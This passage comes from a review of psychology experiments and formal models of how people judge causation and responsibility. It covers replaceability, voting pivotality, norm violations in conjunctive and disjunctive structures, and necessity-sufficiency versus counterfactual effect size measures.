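The credit model still got one pattern wrong. When one success is enough and all three players are equally skilled, the model gives each player 0.22 if they succeed 30% of the time, but only 0.06 if they succeed 70% of the time, because skilled teammates make each other redundant. Participants rated the players in these two teams about the same. Gerstenberg and colleagues mention another possibility, that people imagine a win and consider who probably succeeded. But given a win, each player's chance of having succeeded is 46%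 in the weaker team and 72% in the stronger one, so this explanation wrongly predicts higher ratings for the stronger team's players.

Participants may have focused on winning partly because of the setting. A game has an obvious good outcome, so they could easily have read "critical for the team's result" as "critical for winning". People might count both outcomes in a decision where each has pros and cons.

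A separate group of 61 students estimated how much effort each player would make, and their answers mostly followed the criticality ratings. But when the team needed every player, the students expected weaker players to try harder, whereas the criticality ratings were high regardless of skill.

### Who else could have done it

The substitutes in these experiments were team members with their own tasks. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) looked instead at people who took no part but could have stepped in. In its main story, a village builds a ship, which requires one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor.

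If we remove the carpenter and leave the job unfilled, there is no ship. The same is true of the blacksmith and the tailor, so all three are equally pivotal. Replacing the carpenter is different. We imagine that the carpenter had said no and that the village had then asked its other carpenters one by one. If any of them would have agreed, the village would still have had its ship. With n other carpenters, where carpenter i would have agreed with probability pᵢ, the probability of finding a replacement is

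replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The model predicts that a person's responsibility falls as their replaceability rises. With three possible replacements, replaceability is 0.58 if each would agree with a probability of 0.25, and 0.98 if each would agree with a probability of 0.75.

The law uses both kinds of comparison. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's action, while the "reasonable person" standard compares the defendant with someone else in the same position. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people may imagine a different action when they judge what someone did, and a different person when they judge the person as a whole, but their experiments didn't test this.

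Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half rated how responsible craftspeople were for a finished ship, and half rated how responsible gears were for a working machine. In the first experiment, each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the most difference. For craftspeople, the fitted ratings fell from about 88 out of 100 with no replacement to 77 with one and 66 with three.

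The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings for craftspeople and 0.96 with those for gears. These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they look, because the researchers chose the value of p that fitted best, and the model then makes only four different predictions. A simple count of the people around, or the formula 1/(N + 1), would also predict a fall in ratings.

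The second experiment was a better test because it also varied how busy each possible replacement was or, for gears, how brittle. A craftsperson with four possible replacements received an average responsibility rating of 69.5 when all four were busy and 63.3 when all four were available. A simple count of replacements can't explain the difference, since there were four in both cases. The correlations were 0.91 for craftspeople and 0.92 for gears. But the effect was small, and about a third of participants gave ratings closest to a model that assigns every contributor the same responsibility.

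The third experiment varied how available the actual contributor had been. Participants assigned more responsibility to contributors who had been more available, clearly for gears but only tentatively for people. An older theory, counterfactual potency, predicts the opposite, because it multiplies the probability that the contributor would have been unavailable by the probability that the outcome would then have changed. Under that theory, a busy carpenter who helped anyway should get more responsibility than one with plenty of time. The researchers added the contributor's availability to their own model as a separate factor, and the model's predictions then correlated with the ratings at 0.92 for people and 0.98 for gears, compared with 0.63 and 0.12 for counterfactual potency.

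Replaceability alone does not explain why the contributor's own availability should matter. Participants' comments suggest that they inferred other things from availability, such as that a busy craftsperson had less energy for the ship or that a sturdy gear would support the machine for longer.

All three experiments used successful outcomes. If the model also holds for harmful outcomes, "if I don't do it, someone else will" would count as a partial excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg cite earlier research in which participants were more willing to kill a mouse for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. This result fits the model, although markets differ from individual decisions in other ways.

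### What a vote reveals about the voter

Langenhoff and colleagues' model includes both an action's causal role and what the action reveals about the person. They measured what an action reveals by how surprising it was. If neither a committee member's party nor the apparent quality of a policy explains a vote, the vote probably reflects the member's own preference. They measured a vote's causal role by combining its pivotality with the number of people who voted for the same result.

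Participants read about small committees much like those in the 2015 voting study. The number of votes a policy needed and the other members' votes determined how pivotal a member's vote was, while party membership shaped how people expected that member to vote. A vote for the other party's policy was even more surprising if everyone else voted against it.

In the first experiment, 40 participants rated how surprising and how important individual votes were. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the surprise ratings and 0.92 with the importance ratings. Pivotality alone correlated at 0.88 with the importance ratings, so including the number of causes improved the predictions.

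The number of causes, rather than criticality, could explain the bystander case, since ten people who fail to help are ten causes of the harm. The two explanations can also make opposite predictions. If a policy needs all five votes on a committee and gets them, each vote is pivotal and was indispensable from the start. If the policy needs one vote and only one member supports it, that vote is also pivotal, but any of the other four members could have cast it instead. Participants rated the lone vote about 22 points more important, whereas criticality predicts higher ratings for the votes in the unanimous committee. However, the lone supporter was also voting against the party line, which may have affected the ratings.

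In the second experiment, 208 other participants rated responsibility in 170 situations, and causal role predicted their ratings much better than surprise did. In the 24 situations that both experiments shared, each extra point of importance went with 0.43 extra points of responsibility, and each extra point of surprise with 0.14. Across all 170 situations, causal role alone correlated with the ratings at 0.76, surprise alone at 0.29, and both together at 0.77. A statistical comparison supported keeping surprise in the model, although surprise improved the fit only slightly.

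The researchers expected character to matter more in moral cases. In the third experiment, some participants judged votes to change the font of government documents, and others judged votes to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Pivotality raised responsibility by an estimated 38 points for the font and 9 points for corporal punishment, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One reason may be that average responsibility was already 78 for corporal punishment, compared with 66 for the font, which left less room for pivotality to raise it.

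The fourth experiment did not confirm the shift. Its 50 participants judged 24 policies that ranged from harmless to very bad, and importance mattered about as much for the bad policies as for the neutral ones. The wording may explain the difference. Participants in the third experiment judged responsibility for corporal punishment "being introduced in schools", which sounds like a moral question, while those in the fourth judged responsibility for "the policy passing".

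The fourth experiment also compared responsibility with moral wrongness. On a standardized scale, importance had a weight of 0.72 and surprise a weight of 0.09 in judgments of responsibility, compared with −0.06 and 0.43 in judgments of wrongness. Participants therefore held a voter less responsible for the result when the vote made little difference, but did not judge the vote less wrong. The large weight on importance needs some caution because participants rated importance and responsibility on the same screen, and the average ratings correlated at 0.99. Many participants may have treated the two questions as nearly the same.

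## How normality raises or lowers causal ratings

Expectations affect ratings of causes as well as judgments of responsibility for votes. An unexpected event can seem more of a cause or less of one, depending on whether the outcome needed every contribution.

Psychologists call an event abnormal if it breaks a norm, which can be statistical (what usually happens) or prescriptive (what ought to happen). Winters in Oregon are usually cloudy, so a sunny one would break a statistical norm. Police officers ought to respect a suspect's rights, so an officer who doesn't breaks a prescriptive norm, even if most officers behave the same way. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) give both examples in *Normality and actual causal strength*. They treat normality as a single quantity because earlier experiments had found that breaking either kind of norm shifts causal ratings in the same direction. They leave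 open how people combine the two kinds.

### The pen case

Knobe and Fraser's 2008 experiment, the best known on this subject, uses the earlier story of the professor and the assistant who take the last pens from a receptionist's desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders.

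The structure is conjunctive, since one pen would have remained if either person had not taken one. Both people pass the but-for test, so the formula 1/(N + 1) gives each full responsibility. But participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem.

Professors and assistants differ in more than whether they may take pens, so this result alone doesn't show that the rule mattered. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) compared the story with a version in which professors could take pens too. Both groups still usually took them, so only the prescriptive norm had changed. In that version, participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. This effect is called abnormal inflation, and it means that people rate an event in a conjunctive structure as more of a cause when it is abnormal.

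In Roxborough and Cumby's (2009) version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors weren't allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to name the professor and not the assistant as the cause, so higher causal ratings are not just a reaction to rare behavior. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) kept the story the same and compared readers with different moral views. People who thought abortion was wrong were more likely to judge that a doctor who performed one had caused a further outcome. This evidence is weaker because people who disagree about abortion also disagree about much else.

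Inflation also occurs when someone breaks a norm by failing to act. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports that it occurs when people judge what will cause a future outcome, too. Inflation has by far the most evidence of any effect of normality on causal ratings.

### When the other contribution is abnormal

In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern in ordinary judgment. They found that in a conjunctive structure, people rate an event as less of a cause when the other contribution is abnormal. They called this effect superseding, and later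 papers call it supersession.

In one story, Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same moment and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is always supposed to be there, while Billy is either supposed to be there too or has orders to stay away. For some participants the detector needs two people to set it off, and for others one is enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Suzy caused the detector to go off.

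In another story, which involves no wrongdoing, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, getting heads and a total of 12. In the conjunctive version, he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is either 2, which the total has a 35/36 chance of exceeding, or 11, which it has a 1/36 chance of exceeding. In the disjunctive version, he wins if either the coin or the dice succeed. Participants rated how much they agreed that Alex won because of the coin flip.

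| Rated event | The outcome needs | Other event normal | Other event abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's arrival (234 participants) | Both people | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| | Either person | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| The coin flip (107 participants) | Both successes | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| | Either success | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Supersession was large in both conjunctive versions. In the disjunctive versions, the small differences were not statistically significant.

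Pivotality cannot explain this pattern. When the detector needs two people, Suzy is pivotal whether or not Billy was allowed to be there, yet her rating falls by more than a point and a half when he wasn't. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that people also consider whether her arrival would have been enough in other circumstances. If Billy broke a rule, people can easily imagine him obeying it, in which case Suzy alone would not have set off the detector. When the detector needs only one person, Suzy sets it off whatever Billy does.

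The effect also occurs when the outcome is good. In a further experiment with 120 participants, Suzy and Billy log on to a central computer at the same time, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. When the emails contained dangerous viruses, so that deleting them was good, Suzy's causal rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if Billy had broken a rule by logging on. Suzy did not need to be excused for a good result, so a wish to excuse her would not by itself explain the lower rating.

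### Abnormal deflation

The motion detector experiment asked only about Suzy. Icard and colleagues had devised a formula that predicted that breaking a norm would make Billy less of a cause in a disjunctive structure. Nobody had tested this prediction, so they asked about him. They call the predicted effect abnormal deflation.

Their first experiment varied the causal structure (conjunctive or disjunctive), whether Billy kept or broke a prescriptive norm, and which of four stories was used. Suzy always behaved properly. Each participant read only one of the 16 combinations. Besides the motion detector, the stories were about a bridge collapse, a computer network that loses information and a car that two people manage to start. The researchers recruited 480 people online and excluded 54 who wrongly answered a question about the norm or the causal structure, leaving 426.

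The second experiment used the same design with four new stories about statistical norms. In one story, a professor applies to two university committees for new computers. The budget committee approves almost all applications in one version and almost none in the other, but both committees approve the professor's. The researchers recruited 480 new participants and excluded 110, leaving 370. The table shows their average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the event in question caused the outcome.

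| Norm | Structure | Event broke the norm | Event fitted the norm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 | +2.24 |
| Prescriptive | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 | −0.93 |
| Statistical | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 | +1.00 |
| Statistical | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 | −0.78 |

All four differences were statistically significant, so the effect reversed direction when the causal structure changed, for both kinds of norm. This counts against the view that people simply call the blameworthy person the cause, because Billy's causal rating fell when he did something wrong.

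Deflation was weaker than inflation, particularly for prescriptive norms. After allowing for differences between stories, Billy's conduct accounted for about 27% of the remaining variation in the conjunctive ratings and 5% in the disjunctive ones. For statistical norms, the figures were 8% and 4%. Deflation was about equally strong in every story, but inflation in the first experiment varied and was weakest in the car story, the one with a good outcome.

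The exclusions in the second experiment are a reason for some caution about its results. Of the 370 people who remained, 204 had read conjunctive stories and 166 disjunctive ones. If the 480 recruits were split evenly, about twice as many failed the questions in the disjunctive groups as in the conjunctive ones. Perhaps people find it harder to follow a story in which two events happen and either would have been enough for the outcome, and a result from those who did follow it may not describe everyone.

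### Collisions without wrongdoing

Many of these stories feature someone behaving badly, so participants' answers might reflect social reasoning rather than causal judgment. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) tested this in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* using animations of physical interactions, and found the same patterns as in the stories about people.

*Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025) describes an experiment with an animated soccer field, where two fans can each blow a gray ball towards a red one. If the red ball is far from the goal, both gray balls must hit it to score. If it is close, one is enough. Participants first saw each fan switched on four times and learned that one always worked and the other worked half the time. Some then saw both fans work and the red ball go in, while others saw neither fan work and no goal.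 The second outcome reverses the structures, because when the red ball is far away, a goal is prevented if either fan fails.

The 73 adults had to choose which fan explained the result. In conjunctive cases, 71% chose the fan whose behavior was less expected. In disjunctive cases, 79% chose the fan whose behavior was more expected. The choice depended on whether the particular outcome was conjunctive or disjunctive, both when the outcome was a goal and when it was the lack of one. In two similar experiments, in which spinning stars power a music box, the corresponding figures were 78% and 79% with 51 adults, and 67% and 86% with 55 adults. The 67% was not significantly different from chance.

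These results support the reversal, but a forced choice cannot show which rating changed. An adult who picks the reliable fan may rate the unreliable one as less causal, which would be deflation, or the reliable one as more causal.

Children aged five to seven answered differently. Across the two experiments with stars, 61 of 64 children chose the normal cause regardless of the structure. With the fans, their choices varied with the structure: 94% chose the normal cause in disjunctive cases and 57% in conjunctive ones. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism made it easier to imagine what would otherwise have happened. In an earlier study by Samland and colleagues, which turned the pen story into one about bears and hedgehogs, five-year-olds picked the animal that broke the rule. But they did so even when the animal didn't know the rule, so they may just have been matching a bad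 result to a badly behaved animal. More than half the children in Ozdemir and Walker's experiments first gave another reasonable answer, "both".

### Two abnormal events at once

*An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) tested how people judge causation in conjunctive structures when both contributors break a norm. In one story, a library has two copies of a new book, and Sam and Brook each take one. Each of them either borrows it properly or, barred from borrowing by late fees, slips it into a bag. A third reader then finds none left. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Sam caused this.

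The first experiment used five stories about moral norms and had 1,000 participants after exclusions. The second had 3,000 participants after 2,060 exclusions and used norms of proper functioning, which concern how a machine or an organ is supposed to work. For example, a machine buzzes if two wires touch a battery, and each wire may or may not be meant to touch it. The table shows how much the rating of one event changed.

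| Change | Moral norms | Proper functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Rated event becomes abnormal, other event is normal | +2.30 | +0.98 |
| Rated event becomes abnormal, other event is abnormal | +2.75 | +1.55 |
| Other event becomes abnormal, rated event is normal | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| Other event becomes abnormal, rated event is abnormal | −0.43 | −0.92 |

Inflation was stronger when the other event was also abnormal, and supersession was weaker when the rated event was abnormal. The formula that predicted deflation also predicted this interaction, and the researchers registered the prediction in advance. The interaction is only about half a point on the scale, and detecting it reliably required samples of this size.

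The figures are also inconsistent with the idea that contributors share a fixed amount of causation. Participants rated only Sam, but the stories treat Sam and Brook alike, so Brook's ratings should follow the same pattern. If Sam alone steals a book, Sam's rating rises by 2.30 points and Brook's should fall by only 0.88. If both steal, each rating should be 1.87 points higher than if neither had. In the stories about machines and organs, ratings are almost the same with two malfunctions as with none. Moral wrongdoing may therefore raise ratings in a way that malfunction doesn't, though the stories also differ in other ways.

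People can also name two events together as the cause. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, give the example of a stomachache after a plate of chocolate cake and blueberry pie. Someone who eats chocolate cake at every meal but rarely adds pie might blame the pie rather than the whole plate. In their experiments, ratings of a pair of events depended on how probable the events were, and simply combining the ratings of the individual events did not reproduce the ratings of the pair.

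### How well the effects hold up

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* reports the most detailed replication. In its scenario, Joe draws a ball blindly from each of two boxes, gets a green ball from the left and a blue one from the right, and wins a dollar. In one experiment he needs both colors to win, and in the other either is enough. The researchers varied the share of green balls and the share of blue balls independently, from 10% to 100%. About 1,000 people took part in each experiment, and most rated five cases.

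Inflation, supersession and deflation all appeared. Given samples this large and Gill and colleagues' 4,000 participants, there is little reason to doubt inflation or supersession in simple conjunctive cases. Deflation also has good support here, and it was fairly even across the range of probabilities. Inflation was weak between 30% and 80% and strongest near certainty. When every ball in the left box was green, the average rating of the green draw was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the trend in the other cases predicted between 0.41 and 0.44. Inflation's greater size in other studies may therefore come partly from comparing extremes, such as "almost always" with "almost never".

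The claim that supersession disappears in disjunctive structures is less secure. When either color was enough to win, participants rated the green draw slightly lower as the blue one became more likely, the reverse of ordinary supersession. Most of this decrease came from cases where a blue ball was certain, but a tiny effect remained when those cases were excluded. Kominsky and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small with their much smaller samples. Even when blue was certain and Joe could not lose, the green draw had an average rating of 0.64.

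When one ball was certain, the probability of the other also no longer detectably affected participants' ratings of the certain ball. The exception was the conjunctive game, where the rating dropped when both balls were certain.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, found more serious limits. In their animated story, Tom and Ben occupy two parking spaces on a Friday, and a delivery truck cannot park. If the truck needs one space, blocking it takes both drivers. If it needs two, either driver alone is enough. Tom parks there every day, and Ben either does the same or parks there only that Friday. Some participants saw a sign warning drivers about the truck, and others did not. The 453 people in the analysis rated each driver from 0 to 10.

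When both drivers were needed to block the truck and there was a sign, participants gave Ben, who acted infrequently, a higher causal rating than Tom (6.07 to 4.86). Without the sign, the difference was not significant. Inflation from statistical norms may therefore depend on whether the result was foreseeable, at least when the contributors are people. When either driver was enough, participants rated Tom higher, as expected under deflation, but only by half a point (6.66 to 6.16). The difference was smaller and not significant among participants who saw the sign.

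The experiment did provide some evidence against a rival explanation, that people match rare outcomes to rare causes and common outcomes to common ones. Matching alone could produce both inflation and deflation, because an infrequent contributor normally makes a conjunctive outcome rare, while a frequent one makes a disjunctive outcome common. In this experiment, the truck came only on Fridays, so the outcome was equally rare in both structures, and the pattern still reversed between them. But Kirfel and Lagnado did not test a common outcome.

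In the second experiment, with 735 participants, the truck could come on any day, on average once every nine days or once every four weeks. How often Ben parked then made no detectable difference to causal ratings in either structure. Most experiments on normality use stories in which the contributions fully determine the outcome. If this null result holds up, statistical norms may affect ratings much less when luck also plays a part, as it usually does.

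Participants in the first parking experiment also gave higher causal ratings overall when either driver was enough (6.52) than when both were needed (5.27). Suzy's ratings in the motion detector case showed the same tendency. Pivotality predicts the opposite pattern, which is what the team games showed, so causal ratings and responsibility ratings may follow different rules.

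## Formulas for causal strength, and how they differ

A formula for causal strength uses the rule that produced an outcome and the normality of each event to calculate how much each event counts as the cause. The ratings in the last section are hard for such a formula to match, because it has to produce inflation and supersession when the outcome needs both events, but deflation and little or no effect of the other event's normality when either event is enough.

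Below, C is the candidate cause, A is the other event and E is the outcome, and all three occurred. P(C) and P(A) measure how normal C and A are on a scale from 0 to 1. For statistical norms, they are probabilities.

### Why older measures fall short

Most older measures of causal strength compare the probability of the outcome with and without the cause. Icard and colleagues worked out what several of them imply for the two structures, including these:

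- Probability raising, P(E | C) − P(E), is the amount by which C raises the probability of E above its overall level.
- The contrast, P(E | C) − P(E | not C), compares the probability of E with C and without it.
- Causal power divides the contrast by the probability that E fails to occur without C. This corrects for the fact that the contrast is always small when the outcome was likely anyway.

| Measure | Outcome needs both events | Either event is enough |
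|---|---|---|
| Probability raising | (1 − P(C)) × P(A) | (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(A)) |
| Contrast | P(A) | 1 − P(A) |
| Causal power | P(A) | 1 |

In the conjunctive column, every value rises with P(A), so all three measures reproduce supersession. Only probability raising also reproduces inflation, because its value rises as C becomes less normal. But its value also rises this way in the disjunctive column, where people's ratings fall.

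When either of two events is enough to produce the outcome, the contrast ranks the more normal event higher, as people do, but it doesn't capture how an event's own normality affects its rating. Suppose P(C) is 0.1 and P(A) is 0.9. The contrast gives C 0.1 and A 0.9, and each value depends only on the probability of the other event. If C became more normal, its value would stay at 0.1, whereas participants rated an event higher when that event was normal.

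Icard and colleagues also checked the measures in a published survey of the field. None reproduced more than two of the three patterns known at the time, which were inflation, supersession and the absence of supersession in disjunctive structures. Icard and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since many of the measures were meant for general causation or scientific use.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

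Their own measure rests on the hypothesis that when people judge C, they imagine other ways things could have gone, and imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. Earlier studies gave this some support, since participants who had to supply an alternative to a story tended to mention possibilities that were frequent or morally good. P(C) therefore stands for how likely people are to imagine C occurring, and it reflects both statistical and moral norms.

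The calculation has four steps:

1. Imagine C present with probability P(C), and absent otherwise.
2. If C is absent, keep A as it actually was and check whether E fails to occur. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If C is present, imagine A afresh, with probability P(A), and check whether E occurs. This tests whether C is sufficient.
4. Repeat many times. C's causal strength is the proportion of tests it passes.

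As a formula,

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

The necessity test holds A fixed because a cause seems no weaker when only chance circumstances made it necessary. The sufficiency test lets A vary, since an event that was enough only by luck seems a weak cause.

In the conjunctive case, removing C always prevents E, so necessity is 1. C's presence is enough only if A is also present, so sufficiency is P(A). The strength of C is then

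(1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1

In the disjunctive case, A would have produced E without C, so C's necessity is 0. C is enough to produce E with or without A, so its sufficiency is 1 and its strength is P(C).

With P(C) = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.9, the conjunctive formula gives the abnormal event C a strength of 0.09 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.99. It gives A a strength of 0.09 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.19. In the disjunctive case, C has a strength of 0.1 and A has a strength of 0.9.

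The reversal occurs because people mostly imagine an abnormal event as absent, and so mostly test whether it was necessary for the outcome. It always is in conjunctive structures and never is in disjunctive ones. The conjunctive formula can be written as 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)), which shows that making C abnormal raises its causal strength more when A is abnormal too. Gill and colleagues later found this interaction.

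Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample possibilities this way. The formula could still be correct if people don't, because P(C) and P(A) could stand for any measure of normality.

### Correlation across imagined possibilities

In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) argue that people use a single measure of causal strength rather than testing necessity and sufficiency separately. In their counterfactual effect size model, which extends an earlier proposal by Quillien, people imagine many versions of what happened and consider how much changing C would change E in each. C's causal strength is the standardized average of these changes. If nothing influences both C and E, that strength equals the correlation between C and E across the imagined versions.

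For events that either happen or don't, O’Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, write the correlation as

strength = √( P(C)(1 − P(C)) / (P(E)(1 − P(E))) ) × ( P(E | C) − P(E | not C) )

The last part is the old contrast. The square root compares how much C varies with how much E varies, and it includes the normality of C, which the contrast leaves out.

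We assume for now that people imagine each event at a rate equal to its prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone knew what happened. The two models then give nearly the same strengths in the same example. In the conjunctive case, P(E) is 0.09 and the square root is about 1.05. The contrast is 0.9 for C and 0.1 for A, so their strengths are about 0.94 and 0.10. In the disjunctive case, P(E) is 0.91, which leaves the square root unchanged. The contrasts swap, so the strengths are about 0.10 for C and 0.94 for A.

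The full model adds a pull toward the actual world. Quillien and Lucas took this from a model by Lucas and Kemp of how people answer questions such as "if Alice had drawn a black ball, would she have lost?" For each event, people copy what actually happened with probability s, and otherwise imagine the event according to its prior probability. They therefore imagine an event that occurred with probability

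s + (1 − s) × prior probability

and one that did not occur with probability (1 − s) × prior probability. In Quillien and Lucas's experiments, the best value of s was 0.73. People would then imagine C with probability 0.757 and A with probability 0.973.

| Structure | Event | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, priors alone | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | C (abnormal) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
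| | A (normal) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Either enough | C (abnormal) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| | A (normal) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The pull leaves each ranking unchanged but lowers A's strength in the disjunctive case from 0.94 to 0.49. Most imagined versions now contain C, as the real one did, and A makes no difference in those versions. The pull therefore partly restores the but-for test, because it gives more weight to what would have happened in circumstances like the actual ones.

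### Where the two models disagree

The formulas differ most clearly for disjunctive structures. Under the necessity-sufficiency measure, C's strength is P(C), regardless of how normal A is. The correlation between C and the outcome falls as A becomes more normal, because C makes a difference less often when A is likely. If P(C) is 0.5 and P(A) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.23 using priors alone.

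In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, ratings of Joe's draws from two boxes also fell, but only slightly. Giving more weight to possibilities close to the actual world doesn't remove this mismatch. With s at 0.73, the same change in P(A) lowers C's strength from 0.47 to 0.15, while raising C's own probability from 0.1 to 0.9, with P(A) at 0.5, increases it only from 0.33 to 0.36. Participants' ratings, in contrast, depended much more on an event's own probability than on the other event's.

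The necessity-sufficiency measure does worse on the conjunctive version of Joe's game. As C becomes more normal, the measure's value falls in a straight line, whereas the correlation and participants' ratings both fall along a curve that steepens near certainty. With P(A) at 0.5 and priors alone, the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.41 as P(C) rises from 0.3 to 0.8, then from 0.30 to 0 as P(C) rises from 0.9 to 1.

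Both models have trouble with the overall level of the ratings. Participants rated Suzy higher when either person could set off the motion detector than when both were needed. If both events have a normality of 0.9, the necessity-sufficiency measure gives Suzy almost the same strength in the two cases, 0.90 when either person is enough and 0.91 when both are needed. The correlation from priors gives 0.30 and 0.69, which is clearly the reverse of the participants' order. The correlation is also undefined if one sufficient event is certain, as when every ball in Joe's second box was blue, because the outcome then never varies. Participants still gave the green draw a substantial rating in that case.

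### Experiments that separate them

Quillien and Lucas first reanalyzed nine earlier data sets, including the team games of Zultan, Lagnado and their colleagues. Their model predicted the team-game ratings slightly better than the combination of pivotality and criticality. In the 2013 team experiment, its typical error on results left out of the fitting was 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the combination. This suggests that one calculation might cover both causal and responsibility ratings, though the margin is small. But the necessity-sufficiency measure also fitted the old data well, as did a correlation measure that didn't favor possibilities close to what actually happened, so new experiments were needed to distinguish the three models.

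These experiments used games of chance with more than two causes. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three colored balls to win. One ball in ten is colored in two of the urns, and nine in ten are colored in the other two. The player draws four colored balls, so no single draw was necessary. With necessity at 0, the necessity-sufficiency measure is higher for likely draws. The correlation is higher for unlikely draws, because the player usually gets colored balls from the two easy urns, so winning usually depends on the other two. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws higher ratings (6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale), as the effect size model predicts.

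The next game had three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% colored balls, and the player needed two colored balls. Some participants judged a round in which all three balls were colored, and others a round in which the ball from the 95% urn was black. The table gives the correlation for each successful draw, with and without the pull, beside the average ratings. (The averages leave out participants who failed later questions about the probabilities, but including them hardly changed the results.)

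| What happened | Urn | Priors alone | s = 0.73 | Average rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colored balls | 5% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 5.52 |
| | 50% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 6.52 |
| | 95% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 5.12 |
| Black ball from the 95% urn | 5% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| | 50% | 0.91 | 0.47 | 6.36 |

When all three balls were colored, participants rated the 50% draw highest. In many imagined rounds, the 95% urn supplies one colored ball and the 5% urn supplies none, so the result depends on the 50% urn. The necessity-sufficiency measure instead gives the highest score to the 95% draw, which participants rated lowest.

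The rules and probabilities are the same in both rounds, so a model that uses only the priors has to give the same answers for both. But when the 95% urn produced a black ball, participants switched to rating the 5% draw highest. A pull toward what actually happened can explain the switch. If people stay close to the actual round, they often imagine a black ball from the 95% urn. The player then needs both other draws to succeed, and the 5% draw is the less likely of the two.

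A third game required at least one orange and one purple ball. The one orange urn held 95% colored balls, and the two purple urns held 90% and 5%. When all three draws succeeded, participants rated the orange draw highest (7.44) and the unlikely purple one lowest (4.11). When the 90% urn gave a black ball, they rated the unlikely purple draw above the orange one (7.57 against 6.95). Both models predict these rankings, but the necessity-sufficiency measure better predicted how ratings compared across the two rounds.

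The last experiment used animated pinball. A top flipper sends the ball to one of two lower flippers, which either directs it into a bucket or lets it fall. The 357 participants always saw the ball go in and rated how far the player won because of the top flipper. Ratings averaged 7.11 when the lower flipper that the ball never reached pointed away from its bucket, and 4.95 when it pointed toward it. An unlikely movement of the top flipper raised ratings only when the unreached flipper pointed away, and then only from 6.98 to 7.24. Ratings also depended slightly on which way the unreached flipper usually pointed (6.10 against 5.91). The effect size model predicted this last difference, but the necessity-sufficiency measure did not.

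This table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the average ratings.

| Game | Averages compared | Effect size model | Necessity-sufficiency | Effect size, priors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns, two colored balls needed | 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Orange and purple balls | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Pinball | 8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The assumption that people favor possibilities close to what actually happened has the best support here, because the fit is poor whenever it is removed. Its exact form also seems to matter, since Quillien and Lucas tried two other ways of favoring possibilities that are both likely and close to what happened, and neither reproduced the ratings.

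The choice between correlation and necessity-sufficiency is less settled. Each correlation in the table is calculated from very few averages, and the researchers chose s to fit the same three games. Icard and colleagues also suggested definitions of necessity and sufficiency for larger structures but never committed to one. Quillien and Lucas used these suggested definitions, and concede that others might do better.

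Cases of double prevention don't distinguish between the models. In one example, Mike knocks a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter bumps into Jack, so the bottle falls and breaks. The bottle would have survived without Mike's knock or without Peter's bump, but people tend to call only Mike's knock the cause. Philosophers have often used such cases to argue against counterfactual accounts of causation. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the effect size model to 408 people's judgments of an animated version. The model's values were 0.89 for the event in Mike's role and 0.44 for the event in Peter's role. When participants had first imagined the scene without the event in Peter's role, the values were closer together, at 0.78 and 0.59, and so were the participants' ratings.

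The necessity-sufficiency measure had already explained the same data. It implies that participants often pictured the scene without the event in Mike's role, while the effect size model implies that they mostly pictured everything happening as it did. Evidence about what people imagine might therefore distinguish the two models, even though the ratings cannot.

### Selecting a pair of causes

Both formulas score one event at a time. Konuk and colleagues extend them to pairs by treating each pair as a single event that happens only if both of its parts happen.

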